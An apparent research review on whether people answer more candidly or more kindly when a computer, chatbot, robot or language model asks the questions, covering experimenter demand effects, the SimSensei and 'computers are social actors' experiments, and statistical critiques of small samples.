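Later work supports the view that differences are hard to distort. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested 236 students and two online samples to see what a dishonest researcher could achieve by using strong hints to push two groups in opposite directions. The hints did not eliminate or reverse any of the known differences. For example, people usually overpay for a small chance of a prize, and students who were told that bidding less would be a favour still offered an average of $1.74 for a one-in-ten chance of $10, which has an expected value of $1.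 But where the true difference was zero, the hints could create a false one in the larger online samples. A developer comparing two versions of a model that users like about equally faces a similar risk if anything about the comparison shows which version the developer prefers.

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that explicit cues about the answers researchers wanted had no effect among 2,254 people, even in a task about giving money away. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that demand effects are likely to be limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

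### When the product asks about itself

Good design in this literature largely means hiding the hypothesis from participants. Winichakul and colleagues note that most published economic experiments do this, for example by describing choices in abstract terms or by showing each participant only one condition. An AI product that asks people about AI can hardly do the same. Respondents can see that the question is about AI and know that the company sells it, so they can easily guess which answer would be welcome. They may well also assume that the company will read their answers.

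Companies also tend to report single percentages, such as the share of people who say AI has helped them at work. A shared error can cancel out when groups are compared, but it remains in a single percentage.

The reassuring figure of 0.13 standard deviations also doesn't carry over easily to AI interviewers. In the model, a hint gives a valid bound only if it is at least as convincing as the cues participants already have about the hypothesis, and those cues are strong when the hypothesis is obvious. Respondents may not believe a company that says it expects low ratings, which would make the bounding method harder to use on an AI interviewer. The wish to please a firm may also be stronger or weaker than the wish to please a researcher. De Quidt and colleagues allow for this possibility, but their experiments didn't compare the two.

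Both of Zizzo's kinds of demand could affect people's answers. Respondents who like the company may not want to disappoint it. Others may take "How has AI changed your work?" as a request for a change and search their memory for one, even if little has changed. Removing the company's name might help with the first group but would not help with the second. A machine can also make the wanted answer explicit. In experiments by Clifford Nass, who studied how people treat computers, a computer praised its own performance.

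More obvious cues don't necessarily cause more bias. Orne suspected from his laboratory work that cues work best when they convey the purpose without being blatant. He thought people who become fully aware of what the experimenter wants may "lean over backwards to be honest" and so bias their answers in the opposite direction. In the 2018 study, however, the strong hints were as blatant as possible and had the larger effect, though participants were deciding about small sums of money and probably few had strong feelings about the researchers.

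Many people have strong feelings about AI, and for someone hostile to it, sensing what the company wants could push ratings up or down. The most obvious possibility is that a respondent who thinks the company wants praise defies it by giving a useful tool two stars instead of the four it deserved. Hostile respondents may also exaggerate harms to influence what the company does. De Quidt and colleagues treat that motive as separate from demand effects, since such respondents are pursuing their own aims, but it would also lower the ratings.

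Other hostile respondents may be too generous. Someone who has agreed to an interview, perhaps for pay, may feel obliged to name a few benefits of AI. Orne also compared leaning over backwards to how people favour those they dislike in an effort to be fair, and a critic of AI who is conscious of being a critic might do the same. The direction of the bias also depends on what respondents think the company wants to hear. If its executives often warn about the dangers of AI, a critic who wants to please may add extra worries, while a defiant one may hold some back.

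Only 5% of participants defied the strong hints in 2018. If 65% of respondents raise their rating by 10 points to please the asker and 5% lower theirs by 10 to spite the asker, the average rises by 6 points. Defiance may be more common when a technology company is asking. If 35% raised their rating by 10 points and 35% lowered theirs by 10, the average would be correct. But if those who raised it were mostly admirers of AI and those who lowered it were mostly critics, the public would look more divided than it is.

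## Are people more candid with a machine than with a person?

Questions about drinking, debts or low moods can make people worry that the asker will disapprove of them, which is different from wanting to please or spite a company. A machine might remove that worry. In 1996 Weisband and Kiesler pooled earlier studies and found that people disclosed more about themselves to computers than through older methods, especially about anything illegal or stigmatised. They suggested that respondents felt their answers "disappear" into the computer.

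With a computer form, no interviewer is in the room and nobody follows the answers as the respondent gives them. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues describe a technique from drug surveys that separates these two conditions. The interviewer asks the question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on paper and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though the interviewer is sitting in front of them and somebody will open the envelope later. People may therefore hold back because they believe someone is judging their answers at that moment.

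### One interviewer described in two ways

Gratch and colleagues tested this belief with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen who conducts a spoken interview about mental health. She asks where people come from, how easily they sleep and what they are most proud of, and she nods or offers sympathy as they talk. The team recruited 239 adults through the classified-advertising site Craigslist and told a randomly assigned group that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told the rest that a colleague in another room controlled her, and would see and hear them and choose what she said from a set of recordings. They told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity.

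The description didn't always match how the character was controlled. A person chose the character's lines in some sessions and software chose them in others, regardless of what the participant believed, so someone could think they were talking to a program while a hidden operator listened.

After the interview, participants filled in questionnaires. One measured how much they had feared that the interviewer would think badly of them. Another measured impression management, the effort to look good to others, using statements so flattering that few people could truthfully agree with them all. That questionnaire also measured self-deception. Finally, participants answered questions about how usable the system was.

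| Average score | Believed it was automated | Believed a person ran it | Software really ran it | A person really ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a bad opinion | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Self-deception | 66.7 | 68.6 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
| Usability of the system | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

Participants who believed that software was operating the character reported less fear (p = 0.03) and less impression management (p = 0.05, at the usual threshold). Both differences are modest, at a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The paper gives 0.75 for fear, but this doesn't fit its own averages and test statistic. Who or what was actually operating the character made no detectable difference to either score.

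The analysis covers far fewer people than the team recruited. It leaves out 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed, nine in which the software failed, and more than 60 participants who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character. Leaving out this last group undoes some of the protection that random assignment gives, because people who doubt what they are told may differ from people who accept it.

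The questionnaires also measured how people felt and how they presented themselves, not how much they revealed. A journal article led by Lucas seems to cover the same experiment, since Hatmaker's *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor* gives the same figure of 239 recruits. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that the Lucas article also found more open disclosure.

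Even so, this experiment compared talking to a machine while people supposedly listened next door with talking to a machine without an audience. No participant faced a human interviewer. One said of the supposed listeners, "I don't even know these people." Someone who dislikes being overheard by strangers might still talk freely to a doctor in person.

### Faces, voices and friendly wording

If people are more candid with a machine because nobody seems to be there, they might be less candid with a more lifelike one. A voice, a face or a conversational style can increase what researchers call social presence, the respondent's sense of being with someone.

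Tourangeau and colleagues also varied the style of conversation in the web survey where they varied the photograph. Half of their 3,047 respondents got personal wording, such as "Thanks, [name]. Now I'd like to ask you a few questions", and occasional reminders of their earlier answers, such as how often they exercised. The other half read impersonal phrases such as "Thank you for this information". On a 20-point scale of impression management, the averages were 8.91 with personal wording and 8.84 without it. Out of seven possible embarrassing admissions, people made an average of 3.30 with personal wording and 3.27 without it. With so many respondents, a difference of much more than half a point on the impression management scale would probably have shown up, so this is better evidence than most null results that any effect is small.

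*Humanizing self-administered surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2003) describes how the team extended the work to automated telephone surveys. Voices seem to matter little in computer surveys generally. *Does voice matter?*, a paper on another telephone experiment, notes that in recent findings the main advantage comes from answering without an interviewer, and adding a recorded voice brings only marginal gains.

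These results conflict with laboratory experiments. Sproull and colleagues, for instance, found that people presented themselves more favourably to a talking face on a screen than to text. Tourangeau and colleagues found that age, being a student and experience with surveys did not explain the conflict. They suspected that students who know they are in an experiment look for cues about its purpose, as Orne's volunteers did, while people filling in a survey at home have less reason to.

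A chatbot might create more social presence than a photograph because it replies. In *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment*, Schick, Feine and colleagues (2022) had 146 young adults answer the same questions about distress and alcohol on paper, on a web form and to a scripted chatbot, in varying order. The chatbot had an icon and a typing indicator, and made a little small talk. On a seven-point scale of social presence, participants rated the chatbot 2.74 and the web form 1.48. Yet their answers hardly differed between formats. The average score on one distress questionnaire was 19.4 on paper, 19.8 on the web and 19.7 with the chatbot.

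Half of these participants were also told that the research team would review their answers immediately and might follow up. That made no detectable difference either, which fits poorly with the SimSensei result. Perhaps an unseen reviewer bothers people less than someone listening to them speak. The questions may also have been too mild, since the sample showed only moderate distress.

The more serious problem is that participants had only about a minute between versions, so they could remember their previous answers and may have wanted to be consistent. Their alcohol scores correlated at 0.99 between versions, which could reflect memory as much as honesty. Schick and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the first version each person completed and again found no difference, but with roughly 50 people per version, they had too few to detect a small shift. The chatbot's presence score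 was also below the midpoint of the scale, so it was not a very convincing imitation of a person.

Results may differ for more lifelike chatbots. According to *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, the more conversational survey chatbot that Rhim and colleagues tested in 2022 drew more self-disclosure and slightly more socially desirable answers. Schick and colleagues cite other experiments in which chatbots that conversed well or looked more human drew more socially desirable answers to sensitive questions, while less capable ones did not.

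Longer answers aren't necessarily more honest. Someone might tell a friendly chatbot a long story about a difficult year and leave out the worst of it. A researcher who measured only length would conclude that the chatbot had made the person more candid.

The evidence on faces is mixed too. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* describes a laboratory experiment with 235 people that presented one interviewer's voice in four ways: in person, as a recording with no face, and through two animated characters, one with more facial movement than the other. *Talking surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2026) reports that people disclosed less on sensitive questions to an animated face than to a voice alone, and that later work found the same for human and artificial faces. But when Kang and Morie (2013) assigned 294 online workers to a plain text form or an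 animated character with no facial expressions, they found no overall difference in socially desirable answers.

Kang and Morie also had some interviewers admit their own faults before asking about the respondent's. With these interviewers, people who worried a lot about their public image gave less flattering answers than people who worried little. The difference may well be due to chance, because this was one of several comparisons in a preliminary analysis.

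Most of these experiments lasted a single session, whereas people use AI assistants for months. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which patients gave more socially desirable answers over time if they talked repeatedly to a virtual human, and fewer if they used a text-based system. If that holds more widely, a test on first-time users could miss a bias that grows with familiarity.

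### Interviews led by language models

The chatbots and characters in the older experiments mostly followed a script. A language model can ask about something the respondent has just said, which makes it more like a human interviewer. Researchers have begun to compare language models and human interviewers directly.

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 41 university students discussed times when they had needed help with their studies, including a time when they hadn't asked for it. A small language model interviewed 20 of them, and trained but non-expert people interviewed the other 21. Everyone used the same chat window and knew which kind of interviewer they had. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026), which describes the software, summarises the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

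The median interview lasted just under half an hour with either kind of interviewer. The model took about 3 seconds to produce each question and human interviewers took 39, so AI-led interviews averaged 31 questions and human-led ones 14. Students wrote 65% more text in total for the model. Each answer was shorter, at 112 characters compared with 150, but this difference was not statistically significant. Two coders rated the answers for concrete detail on a five-point scale, giving the human-led interviews 3.8 and the AI-led ones 3.6. With so few students, a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points remains possible.

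None of this measures candour, but one result comes close. Five of the 20 students with the AI interviewer used the chat window's button to skip questions, 22 times between them, and none of the 21 with a human interviewer did (p = 0.021, uncorrected for multiple tests). Students may have felt freer to refuse a machine, in which case some of those facing a person may have given an answer they would rather have withheld, or made one up. Or the students with the AI may have skipped questions because it kept probing after they had run out of things to say. Guven and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and five people are too few to settle it.

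The students always knew whether a person or a model was interviewing them, so the effect of talking to a machine is mixed up with the effect of answering twice as many questions. The researchers could have separated the two by using the SimSensei design and leading some students to believe that a person was typing the model's questions.

People say more to an AI interviewer when they speak than when they type. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, assigned 1,039 people in Germany to an interview about migration by text, by voice or in whichever mode they chose. Those who spoke produced about 609 words on average, compared with about 300 for those who typed. In the text interviews, answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange, which suggests fatigue. People might hide an unpopular opinion about migration, but the study compared length, style and how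 respondents rated the experience, not whether they were more honest in one mode.

Only 571 of the 1,039 remained in the analysis. The researchers couldn't match about a quarter of the interviews to the survey records, and some people never finished, especially those who had to use voice. Most of those who had a choice picked text. The people in the voice results may therefore have been unusually comfortable speaking to a machine.

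Krajcovic and colleagues compared two AI interviewers, a photorealistic talking video avatar and a text chatbot. Eighty people in Britain answered follow-up questions to a personality test or to a questionnaire about lapses of attention and memory. People gave more detailed and informative answers to the avatar, but were not significantly more satisfied with it. Some reported delays between turns or found the avatar uncanny.

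The avatar group spoke and the chatbot group typed, so the extra detail may have come from the voice rather than the face. The German study makes this plausible, since its spoken interviews produced twice as many words without a face. The team, some of whom work for a company that sells survey tools, also set aside social desirability bias as a known drawback of having an interviewer. Without a measure of that bias, it's hard to say whether the extra detail was candid.

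### Less fear, and less reason to elaborate

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why people might disclose more to a machine but answer in less depth. Fifteen students talked to a voice bot about their use of AI and then described the interview to a human researcher. Five said they had felt more comfortable or willing to share because they did not feel observed or judged. A student who spoke English as a second language liked that the bot never seemed confused or impatient. But another said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers".

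According to what the researchers call a dual-pathway account, removing the human interviewer has two separate effects. People fear judgement less, so they are more willing to mention something embarrassing. They also feel less obliged to a listener, so they put less effort into explaining it. A student might readily tell a bot that AI wrote half an essay, but not say why or how they felt about handing it in. Whether the bot is an improvement therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to know how common such essays are or to understand students' reasons and feelings.

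The account is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for its second half. Only 21 of the bot's 428 turns asked for an example or further detail. More than a quarter of its turns with a question asked several at once, and people often answered only the first. Some answers may therefore have been shallow because the bot didn't follow them up, not because the students felt less obliged to a machine. The typical answer was also about as long with the bot as in the later conversation with the researcher, though the two conversations had different topics and aren't properly comparable.

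A researcher was also on the video call throughout, sharing the screen that the bot ran on. If the students still felt unobserved, how openly they spoke depended on who they felt was listening, which fits the SimSensei result. That feeling could also make people less candid with a bot. Several students brought up job interviews although nobody had mentioned hiring, and someone who thinks an AI interviewer is assessing them has reason to fear its judgement.

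The Danish experiment offers some support for both halves of the account, since students interviewed by the model wrote shorter answers and were the only ones to skip questions. But it has the same weakness in reverse, because the model asked so many questions that people had less reason to say everything in one answer. A better test would keep the number and wording of follow-up questions constant, vary only what people believe about the interviewer, and record separately how many embarrassing things they mention and how fully they explain each one.

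### Admitting a fault and finding one

Suppose a student has used a chatbot to write coursework and didn't think much of the result. The student might criticise the chatbot frankly to a human interviewer but be guarded about the coursework, because the interviewer may think less of them for it. If the chatbot itself asks, the student might admit to the coursework more readily, since the most obvious judge is gone. But they might also be kinder about the result, out of courtesy towards the chatbot or because the company that made it might mind the criticism.

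People can feel this courtesy even when they know it makes little sense. One student in Zhang and colleagues' study found it awkward to thank the bot because "you're not a you", but thanked it anyway. Being at ease with a machine might even make criticism harder, as it can with a person who has listened well.

The two kinds of candour are partly related, since someone who sees the machine as just a tool may feel neither embarrassed in front of it nor sorry for it. But the SimSensei results on fear and impression management are evidence only about embarrassment.

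In that experiment, participants who believed that software was in charge rated the system's usability at 72.5, and those who believed a person was running it rated it at 68.5 (p = 0.075). So the belief that made people less guarded about themselves also slightly raised their ratings of the machine, if it affected the ratings at all. Gratch and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, neither of which involves politeness. Relief at not being watched may have improved people's opinion of the system, or people may have been more impressed by a character that worked by itself.

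Participants noticed the system's faults. The fully automated version made more mistakes, and they rated it 67.2, compared with 73.9 for the version with a hidden operator. But this gap would be the same even if courtesy had raised everyone's rating by the same amount.

Similar doubts apply to the German interviews. In a questionnaire afterwards, respondents who finished rated the AI interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, yet many said they would prefer an ordinary survey next time. Wuttke and colleagues attribute this mainly to the effort of typing, which is reasonable, since respondents who had typed were the keenest to go back to an ordinary survey.

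The students who talked to the voice bot complained about it quite openly to a human researcher who had helped to build it. One said it kept interrupting, and others said it kept repeating the same phrases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher's role in building the bot could have made criticism harder. Only an experiment in which the bot also asks about itself can show whether the students would have said the same to it.

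## Do people rate a machine more kindly when the machine itself asks?

Clifford Nass and his colleagues ran experiments of that kind in the 1990s, using desktop computers instead of a voice bot. They tested the hypothesis that "computers are social actors" (CASA), which holds that people apply social rules such as politeness to machines without noticing.

Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation* (1996), illustrate the rule with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people, "How am I doing?" Most people would tell him he was doing well. If a pollster called them that evening with the same question, their answers might be less kind and would probably vary more. Koch could make criticism even harder by first saying that he thought he was doing great.

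### A computer that praised its own teaching

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the experiments' procedure from the original scripts. Each student read 20 facts about American life on a computer, such as how many teenagers kiss on the first date. After each fact, the student reported how much they already knew about the subject. Students believed the program used these answers to choose from a stock of 1,000 facts, but everyone saw the same 20.

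People then took a test with 12 questions, and the program marked the same eight answers correct for everyone. As it went through the results, it displayed praise for its own teaching, such as "this computer performed extremely well". This left little doubt about which answer would be polite. The program otherwise gave people few reasons to think of it as a person, since it showed no face and called itself "this computer" rather than "I".

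Finally, the students rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". One group did this on the computer that had taught them, another on an identical computer elsewhere, and a third on paper. The difference between the first group's ratings and the others' is the self-evaluation effect, if switching to another machine or to paper doesn't change ratings for some other reason.

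Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) reported two experiments with this design in *Are people polite to computers?*, each with 30 participants in three groups of 10. In both, people rated the computer more favourably when they answered on that computer than on the other one or on paper. Heyselaar gives the average ratings in the text version as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one.

Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Across the two experiments, d ranged from 1.07 to 2.06. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the same-computer group gave a higher rating than about 86% of the comparison group at the lower figure, and about 98% at the upper figure.

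The second experiment used recorded human speech. Some participants heard the tutor's voice ask for the evaluation, and others heard a different voice on a different computer. The gap in ratings appeared again, but Reeves and Nass report that voices made the interaction no more social than text had. They concluded that people need very little encouragement to be polite to a machine.

Answers on the same computer were also less varied, as with the mayor. In the text experiment, the standard deviation of an adjective's ratings averaged 2.0 on the same computer and 2.5 on the other one. Nass and his colleagues took this as a sign of white lies, since polite answers resemble one another more than honest ones do. The statistical test for this difference is less convincing than it looks, because it counted each of the 21 adjectives as a separate observation even though the same ten people in each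 group rated all of them. One unusually harsh student could have widened the spread on every adjective.

### Courtesy to the computer or to its programmer

After the first experiment, the researchers explained their prediction, and every participant denied having changed an answer to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass concluded that the politeness was unconscious. Participants also said they had not been thinking of the programmer, and the researchers believed them, which is a little awkward given that they did not trust the same people's reports about politeness.

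Reeves and Nass have a better argument, which doesn't depend on people knowing their own motives. People who had used two computers assumed that one programmer had written the software for both. If they were being kind to that programmer, they should have been equally kind on both machines.

Another experiment from the same research programme supports the same conclusion. Human Factors International's newsletter *Cool stuff and UX resources* summarises a 1994 conference paper by Nass, Steuer and Tauber. It describes a test in which the experimenter called the machine "the computer" with some participants and "the programmer" with others. People found the machine more capable and likeable when the experimenter called it a computer. If people had rated the machine highly out of regard for the programmer, mentioning the programmer should have raised the ratings or left them unchanged.

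A demand effect is also a weak explanation for the original gap. Each participant saw only one way of asking, so the comparison would have been hard to spot. Nobody guessed that the number of computers mattered, although people may hide such guesses, as Orne warned.

The change of setting is harder to dismiss. Everyone outside the same-computer group had to stop, move to another machine or pick up a pen, and think back to the session. The break might have made them less enthusiastic or given them time to notice faults. The paper version rules out an effect specific to the second computer, but it also involves a break.

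### What ten people per group can show

Chance differences between small groups can be large. To estimate how many people a study needs, researchers usually ask for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the 5% significance level. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For d = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, the formula gives 392 people per group, and an exact calculation gives 394. With 10 people per group, a study can reliably detect only effects of about d = 1.3 or more, by the exact calculation.

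| True effect, d | People needed per group | Chance of detecting it with 10 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 394 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 26 | 40% |
| 1.3 | about 10 | 79% |

Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 10 people per group, a difference is significant only if the observed d is at least 0.94. If the true effect were 0.2 and many laboratories ran the experiment, most would find no significant difference, and the few with a significant result in the expected direction would report an effect more than four times its true size. If journals preferred those results, readers would mostly see the exaggerated figures. The smallest effect that Nass and his colleagues reported is just above 0.94.

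Even taken at face value, the estimates are imprecise. The smallest, 1.07, has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.0, so the result is compatible with a courtesy effect anywhere from trivial to very large.

Still, chance doesn't easily explain the early findings. If the true effect were 0.2, two independent experiments of this size would both find significant politeness about once in 250 attempts. Either the effect was fairly large among those students, or the published results leave out some of what the researchers tried. Some accounts may also well describe the same participants, so counting each one as another success would be a mistake. The 1994 paper reported 33 people in three groups, while Reeves and Nass describe a first experiment with 22 people in two groups and then a version on paper.

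### Phones, robots and a repeat of the original

Later researchers used larger samples and more lifelike machines. In *Media Equation Revisited* (2009), Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues had 63 people talk for ten minutes to Max, a life-sized animated man on a screen. Max then asked some of them for their opinion, while others filled in a paper questionnaire either in front of him or in another room. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula varied the computer and the website that people used to give their ratings. Carolus and colleagues had people rate a smartphone on that phone, on their own phone or on another phone.

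In an experiment at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, 107 students chatted with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and then gave their ratings aloud to Pepper, to a smaller humanoid robot called NAO, or to a tablet. Heyselaar repeated the text experiment on a desktop computer with 132 people in the Netherlands, leaving out the paper group.

In the table, a positive d means kinder ratings when the machine itself asked, except in the website row, which gives only the size of the difference.

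| Experiment | Machine | People | Comparison | Effect, d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues | Desktop computer | 30 in each of two experiments | Same computer against another computer or paper | 1.07 to 2.06 across comparisons |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Virtual agent | 63 | Agent against paper in the same room | 0.66 for competence, no significant difference on three other scales |
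| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | Computers and websites | 72 | Same computer against another | No significant difference |
| | | | One website condition against the other | 0.49 (0.02 to 0.96) |
| Carolus and colleagues | Smartphone | 108 | Same phone against another | About 0.15 (−0.31 to 0.62) |
| | | | Same phone against the participant's own | 0.57 (0.10 to 1.04) |
| Munich robot experiment | Humanoid robot | 107 | Same robot against another robot | Likeability 0.41 (−0.07 to 0.88), conversation 0.07 (−0.40 to 0.54) |
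| | | | Same robot against a tablet | Likeability −0.06 (−0.54 to 0.41), conversation −0.38 (−0.86 to 0.10) |
| Heyselaar | Desktop computer | 132 | Same computer against another | −0.03 (about −0.38 to 0.31) |

The smartphone figure needs a correction. The reported effect for the same phone against another is 0.015, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.62. The interval should be roughly symmetrical around the estimate, but its midpoint is 0.155. Its width is about right for 36 people per group, so the estimate probably has a misplaced decimal point and should be 0.15. That effect is still small and uncertain, but no longer almost exactly zero.

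Three of the later experiments give an effect size for how people rate a machine when it asks for the rating itself, compared with when another machine of the same general kind asks. One used two phones, one used two humanoid robots and one used two desktop computers. The average effect, weighted by precision, is d = 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37) using likeability scores from the robot experiment, or 0.04 (−0.19 to 0.28) using that experiment's ratings of the conversation instead. This is a rough calculation across very different machines, but it makes an average effect of 1 or more very unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

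A small effect could still matter to a company. Suppose half of an assistant's users would call it good if a third party asked, and that users' underlying opinions follow a bell curve. If having the assistant ask instead shifted responses upward by 0.2 standard deviations, 58% would call it good. A shift of 1 standard deviation would raise that share to 84%.

### Results that favour politeness, and one that goes the other way

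The result for Max is the clearest positive finding in the table, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers made two comparisons on each of four scales, which gave them eight tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant about a third of the time. The pattern is also odd, because the difference appeared only in the comparison with people who filled in the questionnaire in front of Max. People in another room had the least reason to be polite, so their ratings should have been the harshest.

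The smartphone result is hard to interpret for a similar reason. People gave lower ratings when they answered on their own phone than on the phone they were judging. Carolus and colleagues had expected this because they thought people feel closer to their own phone and answer more honestly on it. But ratings dropped little or not at all when people answered on an unfamiliar second phone, which wasn't the phone being judged either. Holding their own phone may have reminded people of a device they liked better.

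Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula found a difference between websites but no significant difference between computers, which suggests that people may not see the physical machine as the one asking. Human Factors International summarises a similar finding, in which people treated one voice on two computers as the same social actor. An AI company might therefore change little by moving a questionnaire to another screen if the same assistant still seems to be asking.

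More recently, Schneider (2022), in *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, also found that people gave a smart speaker better ratings when it asked for them itself. In the study, 100 people talked to an Amazon Echo, which asked them questions and then gave polite, apologetic or impolite feedback. Participants rated the assistant twice, first aloud to the Echo and then in writing on a separate computer.

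Each person gave both ratings, so differences between lenient and harsh people cancel out, which makes this design more sensitive than the earlier ones. But the Echo always asked first, and it asked aloud while the computer asked in writing. People may have rated the Echo lower the second time because they had had more time to think, or because it is easier to be blunt on a form. Schneider also excluded 31 people whose sessions had unintended technical errors. This made the remaining sessions more comparable, but it removed some of the people with the most to complain about, who might have had to choose between honesty and courtesy.

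Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, found the opposite of politeness. Twenty-five people each carried out seven tasks on a handheld computer or an early smartphone. They named fewer things they liked and more things they disliked when the device was present. The researchers thought people's success on the tasks explained their attitudes much better than the device's presence did. Seeing a machine can also remind people of an awkward menu or a button that was hard to press. The result is weak evidence of rudeness because the study had so few participants and used five different devices, but it shows why a rating given with the machine present might be harsher as well as kinder.

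### Why the null results leave room for courtesy

Heyselaar's replication is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original one. It had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.5, and both groups averaged 5.7. But its interval still includes effects of d = 0.2 or 0.3.

The Munich team had planned for a medium to large effect. They later calculated that they would have needed 222 people, about twice as many as they had, to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology. Their likeability result was inconclusive. People rated Pepper 3.05 out of 5 when Pepper asked and 2.78 when the other robot asked, a noticeable but not statistically significant difference. The average was 3.09 when the tablet asked, which a simple account of politeness can't explain.

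The conversation may have been too pleasant to test people's politeness. It lasted about 90 seconds and covered favourite colours and pets. Pepper also said that the laboratory's bare walls made it uncomfortable and that it planned to paint them glitter-pink. The average rating was above 4 out of 5 in every group. People who enjoyed a conversation don't need to lie about it, and ratings that high leave little room for politeness to raise them. The experiment would have tested politeness better if the robot had misheard every answer.

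The contrast between the askers was fairly small, particularly between the two robots. Pepper stopped moving while it asked the questions, and it called itself "robot 1" instead of "me". The tablet read the same questions aloud in a computer voice, which made it more like an interviewer than a silent form would have been. On a five-point scale of social presence, the averages were 2.91 for Pepper, 2.59 for NAO and 2.33 for the tablet.

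The desktop replication has a different problem. In 2022, participants may have assumed that both computers were on the same network and that the first had access to what they typed on the second. Heyselaar points out that they might then have been polite on both. Politeness would have raised both average ratings equally, leaving no difference between them.

Some of the numbers fit this possibility. The replication's average on the second computer was 5.7, close to the original study's 5.6 on the same computer and well above its 4.5 on the second one. The spread of answers on the second computer, 2.1, was also closer to the original spread for supposedly polite answers than for honest ones. But the original participants were Stanford students in the 1990s, and the Dutch participants three decades later may simply have liked the tutor better. Nobody asked the Dutch participants whether they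 thought the computers were connected.

### No effect, a fading effect or a matter of presence

The simplest reading of the evidence is that people have never rated a machine noticeably more kindly because it asked about itself. The largest effects come from the smallest samples, and later positive results used different scales and comparisons. Chance and a preference for publishing positive findings could explain this pattern. The main problem with this reading is that the early experiments found an effect more consistently than chance would suggest.

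Heyselaar favors novelty as the explanation for the change. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly typed documents and emails, so a program that taught them, marked their answers and commented on its own work would have been surprising. On this view, people are polite to a new kind of social machine until they get used to it. Heyselaar notes that researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

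That classification is hard to accept, because few people were familiar with chatbots in 2003. Only 5 of the 107 people in Munich had been in a robot experiment before, and none of the 25 people in the handheld experiment had used such a device. Both machines should have been novel enough to produce politeness, but the robot had no clear effect and the handheld computers had the opposite effect.

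Heyselaar cites evidence that people rate new technology highly at first and then lose interest, but that enthusiasm would raise ratings whether the machine or a third party asked. To produce a self-evaluation effect, novelty would have to make people more considerate towards the machine, not just make them like it more.

A third possibility is that the effect depends on social presence, with people sparing the feelings of something that seems to be there with them but not those of a plain screen. Max and the Echo fit this idea, since both held spoken conversations and drew some kinder ratings. The Munich result doesn't fit, because Pepper clearly had more presence than the tablet but got no kinder ratings. The original research doesn't offer much support either, since adding a voice made no difference there. The photographs and friendly wording that Tourangeau and colleagues added to surveys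 also had little effect on how people presented themselves.

People behave differently when they believe a human is present. In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), 130 students discussed by text which items would be most useful after a plane crash in the desert. Everyone received replies from the same set of scripts, but half believed their partner was a student next door and half believed it was a program. Those who believed they were talking to a student made an average of 11.9 remarks about the relationship, such as compliments, agreement or the occasional hostile comment, compared with 2.8 among those who believed they were talking to a program. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) likewise found that people did more to engage or appease an interviewer they took to be human than one they took to be a computer.

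These experiments count against the strong claim that people treat computers just as they treat one another. They don't show that people are never courteous to machines, since 2.8 remarks is above zero. Neither experiment asked people to rate their partner first in its presence and then in its absence.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, suggest that people have learned habits specific to machines. In the early 1990s, someone faced with a sociable computer had only the habits of human conversation to rely on. Someone who has since used automated helplines, chatbots and voice assistants for years may respond to a new one just as automatically, but with habits learned from those machines. They might thank an assistant and still give it one star without thinking, because they have learned that the rating goes to the company.

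This would explain why the results vary so much between machines and decades, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any result could reflect some learned habit. To make a prediction, a researcher would first have to find out what people are used to doing when that kind of machine asks for a rating.

### Chatbots that people use every day

No experiment published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have had a language model ask people to rate it, then compared their answers with those they gave a third party. The "computers are social actors" (CASA) framework is still a common starting point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that act on a user's behalf, bases its discussion of politeness between people and machines on CASA.

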